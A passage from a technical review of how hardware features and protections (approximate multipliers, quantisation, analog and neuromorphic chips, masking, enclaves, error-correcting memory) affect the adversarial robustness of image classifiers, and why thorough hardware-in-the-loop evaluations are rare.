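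According to *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022), a survey, low-precision networks are in general more accurate under attack than full-precision ones with the same structure. Guesmi and colleagues compared their multiplier with two low-precision formats on CIFAR-10. These are the shares of adversarial examples that transferred from exact networks:

| Attack | Approximate multiplier | 4-bit quantisation | BFloat16 |
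|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38% | 60% | 100% |
| PGD | 31% | 74% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17% | 68% | 100% |

The approximate multiplier clearly beat quantisation here, though the researchers trained the 4-bit network separately, so the comparison is not quite like for like. They rightly argue that an attacker can reverse-engineer a quantised network because it is deterministic, but their multiplier is deterministic too. A fair comparison would adapt the attack to each defence.

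Siddique and Hoque got nearly the opposite result. Under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 8-bit quantisation raised the accuracy of a LeNet-5 with an exact multiplier by 58 points, and replacing that multiplier with L40 then lowered it by 35. The 58-point gain is surprising because BFloat16 also keeps about eight significant bits and gave no protection. However, BFloat16 scales every number separately, while integer quantisation typically uses one step size for many numbers and can badly distort the small ones. The attacker also built the adversarial images on the unquantised network, so the gain is only against transferred attacks.

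*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) studied quantisation more broadly on microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and household devices. It tested three networks, which classified CIFAR-10 images, detected people in photographs and recognised diseases of coffee plants. It compared full-precision, 16-bit and 8-bit versions, using ten attacks and six defences. The 8-bit networks were generally the most robust and the full-precision ones the least. Adversarial examples made on full-precision networks transferred poorly to the quantised ones, though they worked better on 16-bit networks than on 8-bit ones. Quantisation tended to weaken small changes to an image but could amplify large ones.

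They report that quantisation increases the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which would be a real gain in robustness. They also report that it makes the gradients that some attacks estimate explode or vanish, and an attack with bad gradients will overestimate that distance. They included attacks designed to work when gradients are masked, such as Square, which makes the result more credible than one based on PGD alone.

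Six of the ten attacks were white-box, and Costa and Pinto used these only as transferred attacks. They argue that the microcontroller format has no exact gradient, and that attacking a copy of the network converted back to full precision only tests transfer. That is correct if the attack is built entirely on the converted network. But their white-box attacker could also run the forward pass on the 8-bit network itself and use a surrogate gradient for the backward pass. They doubt that the usual approximations apply to this format, but Athalye and colleagues showed that a surrogate gradient can be fairly rough and still work.

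In quantised networks, defences that clean the image first worked very well against small changes but poorly against larger ones. Adversarial training and similar methods kept their benefit and needed no extra computation while the device was running. A designer with a small chip can therefore use both low precision and adversarial training, and this combination is a more demanding control than low precision alone.

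### Precision switching and dedicated detectors

Precision switching is meant to defend a network by randomising its quantisation. The accelerator picks a bit width at random for each image, so the attacker does not know which version of the network will process it. This should help if adversarial images built for one precision fail at another, and Costa and Pinto's transfer results give some support for that.

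The attacker has an easier task here than against most random defences, because there are only a few versions. If the accelerator uses bit width $k$ with probability $p_k$, the average loss is

$$\sum_k p_k\,L(f_k(x), y).$$

With five bit widths, the attacker can compute five gradients per step and get the exact average gradient, apart from any error in the surrogate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues broke EMPIR with a similar average. A test that crafts adversarial images at one precision and evaluates them at another measures only how well the attack transfers between precisions.

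Other designs use extra hardware to look for adversarial inputs. According to Majumdar and colleagues, DNNGuard does this with a separate classifier, which adds high overhead. *DNNShield* replaces the fixed error rate of earlier approximation defences with random sparsification, which leaves out part of the network. An attacker who knows about a separate classifier has to find an image that fools the main network and that the detector classifies as normal. The attacker can do this by adding a term for the detector to the loss, as for the undervolted run above. Attacking random sparsification also requires EOT. The special hardware makes these checks faster, but a tester who has the weights can compute the same functions on an ordinary graphics card. Adaptive tests of such detectors therefore avoid most of the practical difficulties of testing analog and undervolted chips.

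## Do protections against physical attacks affect adversarial robustness?

Most protections against eavesdropping and tampering don't change a model's outputs, so they can't stop an attacker who already has the weights. They can make adversarial examples harder to find by keeping the weights or scores secret, and they can prevent hardware faults from undoing adversarial training. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, rather than measuring robust accuracy with and without a protection. One study of an enclave made this comparison, but it used a weak attack.

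### What each protection changes

Masking hides the numbers a chip is working on by splitting each one into random parts, called shares. To process the number 37, a masked circuit might draw 15 at random and work with 15 and 22. It draws new shares on every run, so the power it uses on either share reveals little about 37. (Real circuits let numbers wrap round at a fixed maximum, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.) For a weighted sum, the method is exact. If $x = x_1 + x_2$, then

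$$Wx = Wx_1 + Wx_2.$$

Steps other than simple sums, such as setting negative values to zero, need more complex circuits, but designers also build these to give the same result as the unmasked computation.

Shuffling does the same multiplications in a different random order on each run, so an attacker measuring power consumption can't tell which weight caused which change. Memory encryption scrambles the weights before they leave the chip and restores them exactly when they return, which defeats a thief who removes the memory module or probes its connection. An enclave also prevents other software on the same machine from reading its contents.

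Error-correcting memory and integrity checks guard against changes to the weights. A typical error-correcting code repairs one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and detects two. An integrity check computes a short fingerprint of the stored weights and compares it with a trusted value. If they differ, the device can reload the weights or stop.

| Protection | Outputs when nothing goes wrong | What it hides | Effect on tampering |
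|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Same, apart from possible rounding | Values that leak through power use or emissions | None by itself |
| Shuffling | Same, apart from possible rounding | Which value leaks at which moment | None by itself |
| Memory encryption | Same | Weights outside the chip | Can make precise changes harder, but needs a separate check to detect them |
| Enclave | Same | Everything inside it | Blocks changes by other software |
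| Error-correcting memory | Same | Nothing | Repairs isolated bit flips |
| Integrity check | Same | Nothing | Detects changed weights |

If the protected hardware $h_1$ computes exactly the same function as the original hardware $h_0$, every adversarial example for one also works on the other. For any fixed set of attacks $A$,

$$R(h_1, A) = R(h_0, A),$$

so the transferred gain $T$ is zero. The effect under adaptation $D$ is also zero for an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can build the same examples as before on an ordinary computer.

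An attacker who depended on a leak can no longer build the attacks in $A_0$, so $D$ can be positive even though $T$ is zero. Reusing old adversarial examples would therefore miss the whole benefit of masking or encryption. Noisy chips usually show the reverse pattern, where old examples fail and new ones work.

### When a protection changes the arithmetic

Masking can introduce small errors when the chip shortens a number. Suppose it drops the last digit, so 37 becomes 3. Shares of 15 and 22 become 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but shares of 18 and 19 become 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The result can therefore be off by one in the last remaining digit, depending on the random shares. A designer can avoid the error with a rounding circuit that uses more resources.

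Shuffling has a similar effect on floating-point sums. As Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a chip adds 0.003 to 8, the result rounds back to 8, and adding 0.003 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.003s first, it gets 0.006, and the total rounds up to 8.0078. Integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow.

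These random errors are normally much smaller than the noise in an analog chip, so they are unlikely to offer the same protection. If ordinary PGD doesn't already average them out, an attacker could use EOT to do so. Like the errors from approximate multipliers, they are most likely to matter for images that only just cross the decision boundary, and the attacker can change those images slightly more to move them further past it.

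Masked circuits usually work with integers, so a designer may first have to quantise the model, which can change transferred robustness considerably. A fair test would compare the masked model with the same quantised model without masking.

### How much does secrecy help?

The benefit of masking and shuffling is limited by how much information would leak without them. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) measured this leakage in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, using an unprotected microcontroller that ran an 8-bit network for classifying handwritten digits. They assumed that the attacker could not see the network's scores. Electromagnetic emissions from the last step, which converts scores to probabilities, revealed all ten scores after five measurements of the same image.

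The researchers used the recovered scores to estimate gradients and build adversarial examples. They report a success rate of 100%, compared with 56.61% for examples transferred from a substitute network. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and was trained on 10% of the training data, labelled by the target.

The 43-point gain is probably too high. The attack with recovered scores runs on the target itself, so any adversarial example it finds has already succeeded. Coqueret and colleagues mention that 10,000 iterations are sometimes not enough to find one, but the 100% success rate doesn't seem to include those failures. The attack also made larger changes, with an average $L_2$ distance of 7.54 compared with 5.80 for the substitute. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 7.54 equals changing all 784 pixels by 0.27, which is easy to see.

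The attack with recovered scores needed 1.9 million requests, compared with 6,000 for the substitute. Most of the 1.9 million were used to learn how a copy of the device leaks, which an attacker has to do only once for all models that use the same software library on that device. The study did not test decision-based attacks, which need only the label. If one of these had worked as well within the same limit, the leaked scores would have added little when the label was visible.

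Other researchers have recovered the model instead of its scores:

- In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), PGD examples built on a copied network transferred to the original at a rate of 98.04%, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. For this network and two others, the transfer rates were close to those of a white-box attack.
- *DeepSteal* (2021) used a memory side channel to read part of the weights, then trained a substitute. Its adversarial examples reduced the target's accuracy to 1–2%, again similar to a white-box attack.
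- Even the architecture helps. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reports that transferred attacks succeeded significantly more often when the substitute had the architecture inferred from hardware leakage.

If attackers can copy a model this well, a protection that stops them could make a large difference. But Qaiss and colleagues doubt that power measurements can reveal a whole modern network. Even in their simulation, where the measurements had no noise, an attacker needed 5,000 power recordings to copy an eight-layer network closely enough to match its accuracy, and 20,000 for an 11-layer network. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. The same kind of attack can recover an encryption key from fewer than ten recordings.

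The paper gives two main reasons why the attack recovers only part of the model. Deep layers receive less varied data than early ones, so the recordings differ too little to tell one candidate weight from another. Rounding also makes different weights produce identical sums. A partial copy still helps build adversarial examples, and PGD examples at $\varepsilon = 5/255$ transferred better when the attacker had recovered more layers.

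With noise set to a level from earlier physical measurements, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million recordings. Lee and colleagues also point out that graphics processors and similar chips do many computations in parallel, so an eavesdropper often sees only their combined total.

The microcontroller result doesn't contradict this, because Coqueret and colleagues had to recover ten scores, whereas copying the weights may require recovering millions of values. A designer with a limited budget might therefore do best to mask the last layer and the step that computes probabilities. This would be pointless if the device reports its scores anyway, or if it runs a published model whose weights anybody can download.

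### An enclave switched on and off

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) measured robust accuracy with and without an enclave. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model, so each participant has a copy and could use it to build adversarial examples against the others. The enclaves in such devices may hold only about 30 MB, while a large image model can exceed 500 MB. The paper's defence, PELTA, therefore hides only the model's first few operations in the enclave.

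PELTA blocks the usual gradient calculation, which needs the derivatives of every layer, by hiding those of the first part of the network, $J_1$. The attacker knows how the loss depends on the hidden part's output, but not how that output depends on the pixels.

The tests used 1,000 images that each network had originally classified correctly. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

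| Network | PGD, no enclave → enclave | APGD, no enclave → enclave |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% → 74.1% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

These gains are very large, but the attacker replaced the hidden derivatives with random ones. The researchers also attacked a pair of networks, one of which was chosen at random to classify each image. With both networks shielded, accuracy was 98.8% under attack and 98.9% under random pixel noise. The attack was therefore no better than adding noise, so we can learn very little from it about what a capable attacker could do.

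Shielding only one of the two networks protected it but made the attack more effective against the other. When the enclave shielded ViT-L/16, that network's accuracy under attack rose from 28.1% to 99.2%, while the unshielded network's accuracy fell from 25.2% to 0.3%.

The simplest way round PELTA is to use an attack that doesn't need gradients. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that PELTA offers no defence against black-box attacks. Their attacker can run the model, but only a limited number of times before the model becomes obsolete. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the black-box attack Square fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on most images at about half this $\varepsilon$. If the attacker had enough runs for Square or a similar attack, robust accuracy would probably be far below 99%.

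The attacker could also make a better guess at $J_1$. Large image models often start from published weights, and the published first layer may be close enough to the hidden one. In ViT-L/16, the hidden part is a linear operation plus constants, so $J_1$ is the same for every image and the attacker would have to learn it only once. Queyrut and colleagues argue that an attacker would lack the time and resources to train a stand-in for the hidden layers, but they did not test one. They also simulated the enclave by withholding its values from the attack, and assumed that nothing leaked from it.

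Hiding part of a model has also worked poorly for privacy. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) compared schemes that put part of a network in an enclave. One of its measures was the generalisation gap, which indicates how much a model may reveal about its training data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap was 15.43% with full access, between 14.58% and 16.51% with five earlier schemes, and 0% with black-box access. These results show that an attacker can learn a great deal from the part left outside the enclave, though they don't measure adversarial robustness.

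### Faults in an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training stores its protection in the weights, so a fault that changes the weights could remove it. In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) looked for bit flips that would make a network easier to fool without noticeably lowering its ordinary accuracy. They simulated the flips on four adversarially trained networks. Their example for LeNet-3, which classifies handwritten digits, is 30 flips among 493,648 bits.

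| Network | Ordinary accuracy, before → after flips | Robustness score, before → after flips | Score without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, handwritten digits | 99.12% → 98.44% | 0.591 → 0.237 | 0.154 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 72.63% → 72.0% | 0.683 → 0.196 | 0.096 |

The flips removed most of what adversarial training had added to the score, and a user who checked only ordinary accuracy would hardly notice. But the score is not robust accuracy. It is the average of

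$$\frac{|f_{\hat{c}}(x) - f_{c^*}(x)|}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $f_{c^*}$ and $f_{\hat{c}}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. This measures confidence, which can change without moving the decision boundary, as the approximate multiplier in the previous section probably showed. Running PGD on the network before and after the flips would show how much protection was really lost.

If the flips do weaken the network, error-correcting memory should help a lot. It would repair 30 flips in 30 different words, restoring the trained weights exactly. It might fail if the attacker flipped several bits in one word. An integrity check would catch those flips too, if it ran after they occurred and before the device used the weights.

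It takes far more random faults to do comparable damage. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small network with three convolutional layers on handwritten digits, then set a growing share of its weights to zero to simulate stuck memory cells. With 40% of the weights stuck, accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ fell from 91.17% to 60.47%.

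The drop in accuracy under PGD is uncertain. With faults, the standard deviation over five runs was 29.54 points, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the average is about 24% to 97%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 98.35% to 70.41%. Dividing accuracy under PGD by ordinary accuracy gives about 93% without faults and 86% with them, so most of the drop came from the network getting worse at recognising ordinary digits.

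Dangarikar and Merkel also found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained ones, with a noticeable difference when more than 20% of weights were stuck. They made this comparison only on unaltered images. The result agrees with Tao and colleagues' simulations, in which analog errors reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more. The researchers hypothesize that faults push the decision boundary back towards the images.

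Unexpectedly, removing the smallest weights before adding the faults did not clearly reduce robustness. A network retrained after 40% of its weights were removed had 81.07% accuracy under PGD with 40% of the remaining weights stuck. The networks with 0% and 80% removed did much worse, so there is no simple trend. The large differences between runs may explain some of this variation.

### Faults on real devices and in data centres

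Experiments on physical devices show that these faults are possible, but the experiments rarely involve adversarial images. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four ImageNet classifiers. After one pulse, the networks with floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy, because the pulse corrupted exponents and turned some weights into invalid numbers. An 8-bit version of VGG-11 still had a top-1 accuracy of about 70%.

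That makes 8-bit weights the safer choice for ordinary accuracy. It may also make the damage harder to spot, since a user would quickly notice a classifier that was always wrong but might keep using one that was right 70% of the time. The study measured only ordinary accuracy, so it is unknown how well such a damaged network resists adversarial images.

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, instead used faults to activate a backdoor. They assumed that somebody had planted it in the network before the network reached the device, a common microcontroller. The network behaved normally until a physical fault altered a value inside it, and then output the class the attacker had chosen.

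The attacker doesn't need to change the image, so a test of robust accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. An integrity check would also miss it if the check's trusted fingerprint came from the already backdoored network. Error-correcting memory can't repair a fault in the computation itself. Running the computation twice and comparing the results should catch the fault, unless the attacker can cause the same fault both times.

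Hommes and colleagues also list 17 earlier experiments or groups of experiments that injected faults into neural networks on real devices. The goal was misclassification in 15 of them and copying the model in the other two. None of the 17 weakened a network with faults and then attacked it with altered images, which Ghavami and colleagues did in simulation.

Research on malware detectors has the same gap. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in detectors built into hardware. In one decision tree, the worst single fault reduced the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. Protecting 16 of the tree's 115 units would limit the loss to 3.3 percentage points, if the protection corrected every fault in those units. The researchers note that earlier studies of evasion assumed the detector's logic was intact. They tested ordinary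 malware, so their results don't show whether combining a fault with disguised malware would reduce detection further.

In data centres, the answer depends largely on which memory is trusted. According to Lee and colleagues, some security analyses of graphics processors treat memory inside the processor's package as safe because an attacker can't easily probe its connections. That assumption is reasonable for eavesdropping, but it doesn't rule out bit flips in the memory cells. Hommes and colleagues cite Rowhammer research on medical-imaging models that run on graphics processors, so the risk extends beyond small devices.

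Confidential computing extends the enclave to a whole graphics processor. It keeps the machine's owner or another customer from reading the model, but the processor still does the same arithmetic, so white-box robustness should not change. It also doesn't stop customers from submitting adversarial images through the normal interface, although it may stop an insider from copying the weights and using them to make much stronger attacks.

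### Which combinations remain untested?

The studies above did not measure several combinations of protection and attack. For each one, the table lists the missing comparison and the closest result so far.

| Protection | Missing comparison | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Robust accuracy with masking on and off, against an attacker who measures emissions | Coqueret and colleagues attacked an unprotected device |
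| Shuffling | The same, including a floating-point model whose sums depend on the order | Qaiss and colleagues simulated unprotected hardware |
| Memory encryption | Strength of a transferred attack with and without access to the memory's contents | *DeepSteal* used partial weights from memory |
| Enclave | Robust accuracy under gradient-free attacks and a trained stand-in for the hidden layers | Queyrut and colleagues used random derivatives |
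| Error-correcting memory | PGD on an adversarially trained network after bit flips, with and without correction | Ghavami and colleagues measured a confidence score |
| Integrity check | Robust accuracy of the answers a device gives before the check notices a change | Ghavami and colleagues assumed no such check |
| Confidential computing on graphics processors | Strength of an insider's attack with and without access to the weights | None of these studies |

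Error-correcting memory would be one of the cheapest protections to test, because the test needs no special chip. A researcher could flip the same bits in two copies of an adversarially trained network, apply the error-correcting code to one of them, and attack both with PGD.

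## Why are thorough evaluations rare?

Thorough evaluations are slow when the hardware exists only in a simulator, and few researchers have the chips that would speed them up. But some tests have used weak attacks even on fast chips that are already on sale. Hardware specialists and machine-learning researchers also tend to measure different things, so it is often unclear who should run a test that needs both kinds of expertise.

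### What the main studies left out

The table below compares four studies from earlier sections with a newer one. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, ran a network that looked for anomalies in sensor data like a lunar rover's. It ran on a neuromorphic chip, which computes with brief pulses called spikes and saves energy by working only when a spike arrives. A three-layer defence reduced PGD's success rate from 82.1% to 18.7%.

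| Study | Physical chips attacked | Network and data | Inputs per test | Attack budget | Adapted attack? | Did the attacker have the target? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lammie and colleagues | 1 analog chip | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10,000, or 1,000 for attacks through the chip | Varied | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Kaczmarek | 1 neuromorphic chip | Spiking network, rover sensor data | Not stated | 10 PGD steps | Apparently | The model, but perhaps not the chip | Settings listed |
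| Majumdar and colleagues | None (1 board used to check the simulation) | DenseNet, CIFAR-10; VGG16, ImageNet | 100 per attack | Not stated | Partly | No, a different simulated device | No link |
| Roy and colleagues | None | Three ResNets; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 10,000, or 1,000 for ImageNet and adapted Square | 30 PGD steps; Square with up to 1,000 queries transferred, 30 adapted | Yes | Yes, in simulation | No link |
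| Guesmi and colleagues, 2020 | None | LeNet-5, handwritten digits; AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | A "limited number" in the white-box test | Not stated | Yes, on LeNet-5 | Yes, in emulation | Unknown |

This selection leaves out other studies, such as the simulations by Tao and colleagues and by Siddique and Hoque, which used only transferred attacks. Of the five studies here, two attacked a physical chip, and only Lammie and colleagues clearly describe using the target chip at every step. None tested a second physical chip. None describes averaging gradients over repeated runs of a physical chip, although noise is a large part of what these chips are supposed to contribute.

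### The cost of a full test

Suppose a tester attacks $N$ images with $Q$ queries each and repeats every query $r$ times to average out noise. If one inference takes $t$ seconds and the inferences run one after another, the test takes

$$N \times Q \times r \times t$$

seconds. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 1,000 queries per image, that makes ten million inferences before any averaging.

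| System | Time per inference | Ten million inferences | With ten repeats per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chip | 1 ms | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Kaczmarek's chip, including overhead on the host computer | 1.35 ms | 3.8 hours | 38 hours |
| Slow simulator | 1 s | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| LeNet-5 with the emulated multiplier from *Defending with Errors* | 9 s | 2.9 years | 29 years |
| VGG-11 with the same multiplier | 2 hours | 2,280 years | 22,800 years |

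Emulating the hardware is slow, so testers use fewer images, fewer queries or both. Roy and colleagues allowed the Square attack up to ten million queries in total on digital hardware for CIFAR-10, but only 30,000 on a simulated crossbar. They attribute the lower limit to the slow emulation.

Using fewer images mainly makes the result less precise. If robust accuracy is about 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly one percentage point with 10,000 images, three with 1,000 and ten with 100. Using fewer queries per image weakens the attack, so the test overestimates robust accuracy, and the margin of error doesn't reflect this bias. Roy and colleagues could have used the same 30,000 queries to attack 100 images with 300 queries each, which would have made the result less precise but tested the hardware better.

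The equipment also contributed to the delay. Guesmi and colleagues needed five to six days to produce one adversarial example on a laptop processor with a GeForce GTX 1050 graphics card. A hundred similar computers could have attacked 1,000 digits in about two months, which is a lot of computing for a small digit classifier, but feasible. A real chip would run faster with the approximate multiplier than with an exact one, so the whole delay came from simulating the multiplier in software.

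More faithful simulation can be slower still. Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues report in *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware* that simulating a graphics processor at the level of its registers might take up to 10,000 days for one layer of a convolutional network. Injecting errors into the software is much faster, but researchers may then miss how the chip divides up the work and how one fault spreads to many results.

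#### Slow attacks on real chips

Testing on a physical chip avoids the need for simulation, but an attack may not be able to use the chip's full speed. In Lammie and colleagues' chip, later layers normally process one image while earlier layers process the next. PGD's steps have to run one after another, so the researchers couldn't overlap them in this way. Because of the long running time and the drift, they used 1,000 images instead of 10,000.

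The restriction applies to successive steps on one image. Different images don't depend on each other, so a tester could in principle keep the assembly line full by advancing many images one step at a time. Lammie and colleagues processed their images one at a time. Their software might make it difficult to process many at once, but the attack itself doesn't prevent it.

Running time explains much less about Kaczmarek's test. His chip took only 1.1 to 1.2 ms per inference, yet PGD ran for just ten steps. Each step could change an input by at most 0.01, so the attack could move it at most 0.1 from its starting point, but one of the tests allowed changes of up to 0.15. An attack that started from the original input could not have reached that limit, and one that started from a random point could have reached only part of the allowed range.

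The other attack in the study, temporal jitter, shifts each spike by a random delay. Kaczmarek classifies it as white-box, but random delays require no knowledge of the model, so the attack is closer to a test of noise tolerance. An attacker who chose the most harmful delays might do considerably better. The chip was fast enough to try such an attack and to run PGD for hundreds of steps.

### Access to the hardware

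Lammie and colleagues all worked at IBM, which made the chip. Their software could record the inputs and outputs of every layer. An outsider with the same chip might have to measure these by other means.

Even researchers with a prototype may have too little time on it. Klein (2025) writes in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that the throughput and availability of analog hardware often limit training with the chip in the loop. An attack with the chip in the loop needs the same kind of access. To speed up the work, Klein built a software model of an analog platform called BrainScaleS-2, and found that analog arithmetic isn't generally associative, so grouping the same operations differently can change the result. A simulator that adds independent noise to an otherwise exact sum could miss this.

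Chips designed only for inference add another obstacle because they don't compute gradients. An adapted attack is still possible, but the tester has to build a software copy of the system and check that it matches the original.

Checking the match is difficult when the manufacturer keeps the design secret. Roy and colleagues note that the errors depend heavily on the memory technology, which a manufacturer might not fully disclose. They present this as an obstacle for attackers, and it hinders independent testers just as much. Gnad and colleagues point out that detailed simulation requires a description of the hardware.

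A tester could instead learn a model of the chip from measurements, as Roy and colleagues did when they trained a small network to imitate their circuit simulator. Lammie and colleagues considered this kind of automated modelling for their hardware-in-the-loop attack but decided against it because it needs a lot of data from each chip. That is reasonable for one experiment, but a determined attacker with one chip and several weeks might decide to collect the data.

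Having only one chip to test also limits an evaluation. According to Klein, analog imperfections vary between devices because of manufacturing differences and change over time with conditions such as temperature. A result from one chip in the laboratory may therefore not hold for another chip from the same production line, or for the same chip outdoors in winter.

### Who measures what?

Researchers use "robustness" to mean different things. Klein uses it to include keeping accuracy when the hardware is noisy. Reliability engineers often mean surviving faults, while much of machine-learning security deals with deliberately altered inputs. A chip can do well by one measure and badly by another.

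The word "adversarial" causes similar confusion. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a network's internal activity for signs of tampering. The paper uses networks and datasets common in adversarial-robustness research, but the "adversarial threats" in its tests are bit flips, both random and carefully chosen. Its measures include detection accuracy, false alarms and how well classification recovers, which are sensible for a tampering detector but don't show how the network responds to images altered to fool it.

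Gnad and colleagues, who study hardware reliability, aimed neutron beams at graphics processors running neural networks on known inputs and counted how often an error changed a network's answer. One of their remedies caps values inside the network, in some networks at 1.3 times the largest value expected in a given layer. This reduces the damage from a fault, but it also changes what the network computes for any input that produces values above the cap. The cap might block some adversarial images, or it might only flatten the gradient and make PGD fail. The beam experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they used known inputs and measured the effects of hardware errors.

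*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, a survey by Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), finds the same division across the field. Studies of new devices often report noise, variability or robustness without defining what the attacker knows, can access or wants to achieve, while software-security research often ignores how new devices interact with the rest of a system. The survey also finds few measurements of power leakage on fabricated neuromorphic and in-memory chips under realistic conditions, so even hardware-security research relies heavily on simulation.

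Benchmarks are similarly divided. Kaczmarek notes that MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for small devices, measures speed and energy but has no track for adversarial robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, measures accuracy under attack but not energy. Circuit designers can therefore publish good MLPerf Tiny results without running PGD, and machine-learning researchers can do well on RobustBench without doing any hardware work.

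The division also affects which failures people look for. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) studied object detectors, which find and label objects in an image. They write that researchers validated the usual defences only against attacks that make a detector miss objects, which lowers both the number of detections and their accuracy. But an attack can also leave the number of detections about the same while making them wrong. A monitor that counts detections would miss this, and Kang and Baek know of no metric that tests for it. They ask whether networks built for neuromorphic arithmetic fail in the usual way, a question that a test on ordinary arithmetic can't answer.

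Some studies do combine these interests. The survey describes a simulation in which Merkel and Su used power measurements from a crossbar to learn enough about the loss to build adversarial inputs, even without knowing the training data. Dangarikar and Merkel combined hardware faults with adversarial training and pruning. As late as 2026, they knew of no earlier work that had studied all three together in convolutional networks.

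### Do certification or law require the test?

None of the main certification schemes or legal rules clearly requires a combined test, though they come close. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme used for products such as smart-card chips, independent laboratories test a product against a stated list of threats. For secure chips, the list usually includes side channels and fault injection. A manufacturer could add adversarial images but doesn't have to.

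Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't require them to test with a particular attack or on the chip inside the product. A developer might therefore argue that results from a graphics card are good enough, though a regulator would have good reason to disagree if the product's chip makes different errors.

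NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends evaluating a system's security and, separately, measuring its performance under conditions similar to deployment. Together, these recommendations support attacking the model on its real hardware, but the organisation still chooses the attack and how much effort to put into it.

A company that sells a chip for its low energy use therefore has little outside pressure to pay for the test. Researchers may also have the wrong incentive, because the easier experiment tends to give the more impressive result. It did for Roy and colleagues, who to their credit also published the results from adapted attacks.

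### Is the gap reasonable?

There is a good case for not worrying much yet that thorough evaluations are rare. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*, an overview of research on such chips, describes fully working prototypes, which are still some way from products that millions of people depend on. Spending months attacking a prototype may be wasteful if the next version has different noise.

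Attackers who want to steal a model may also have easier options than adversarial images. Sorrentino and colleagues describe CiMSAT, an attack on methods that hide the contents of in-memory chips by scrambling them with a secret key. It broke 90% of the 176 configurations tested, each within 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Another attack, MERCURY, used voltage fluctuations to recover a network's architecture from an NVIDIA accelerator running on a programmable chip, with an error rate below 1%.

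But theft and adversarial examples aren't really alternatives, because cheap theft makes an adapted attack cheaper too.

The argument from limited deployment doesn't apply to all the hardware, either. Kaczmarek's neuromorphic chip is a commercial product, and low-precision processors are already common. A tester can buy these and run a large attack on them in hours or days.

Whether the gap is acceptable for a prototype depends on what its designers claim. Ordinary accuracy and energy measurements are enough for an early paper that offers a noisy chip only as a way to save energy. If the designers claim that the noise also protects the model, they need to test it with an adapted attack, even before anyone deploys the chip. Designers who build in extra noise, as Lammie and colleagues suggest, have to do so before manufacturing the chip, and that decision would be expensive to reverse if a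 better attack later removed the benefit.

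## What should a sound evaluation require?

To evaluate a hardware countermeasure properly, a tester has to state what the attacker can access, choose fair comparisons, design attacks for the hardware, check that those attacks work, and repeat the test on several chips. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for software defences that covers much of this, but warns against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. Hardware adds further difficulties, because a tester can't copy a chip exactly, rerun it with the same noise, or publish it with the paper.

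### What the attacker can access

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For hardware, the attacker's access is the hardest part to settle, and it comes in roughly six levels.

| Level | What the attacker has | Attack to run | Closest test so far |
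|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A digital copy of the weights | Build adversarial examples on the copy and transfer them | Tao and colleagues, on simulated crossbars |
| 2 | A simulator of the hardware | Build them on the simulator, including its noise | Lammie and colleagues, on a physical chip |
| 3 | Another chip of the same type | Build them on that chip, or on several | Majumdar and colleagues, on simulated devices |
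| 4 | Queries to the target chip | Run Square, OnePixel or a label-only attack through it | Lammie and colleagues, with OnePixel |
| 5 | Measurements inside the target chip | Run PGD with surrogate gradients from the measured values | Lammie and colleagues, with PGD |
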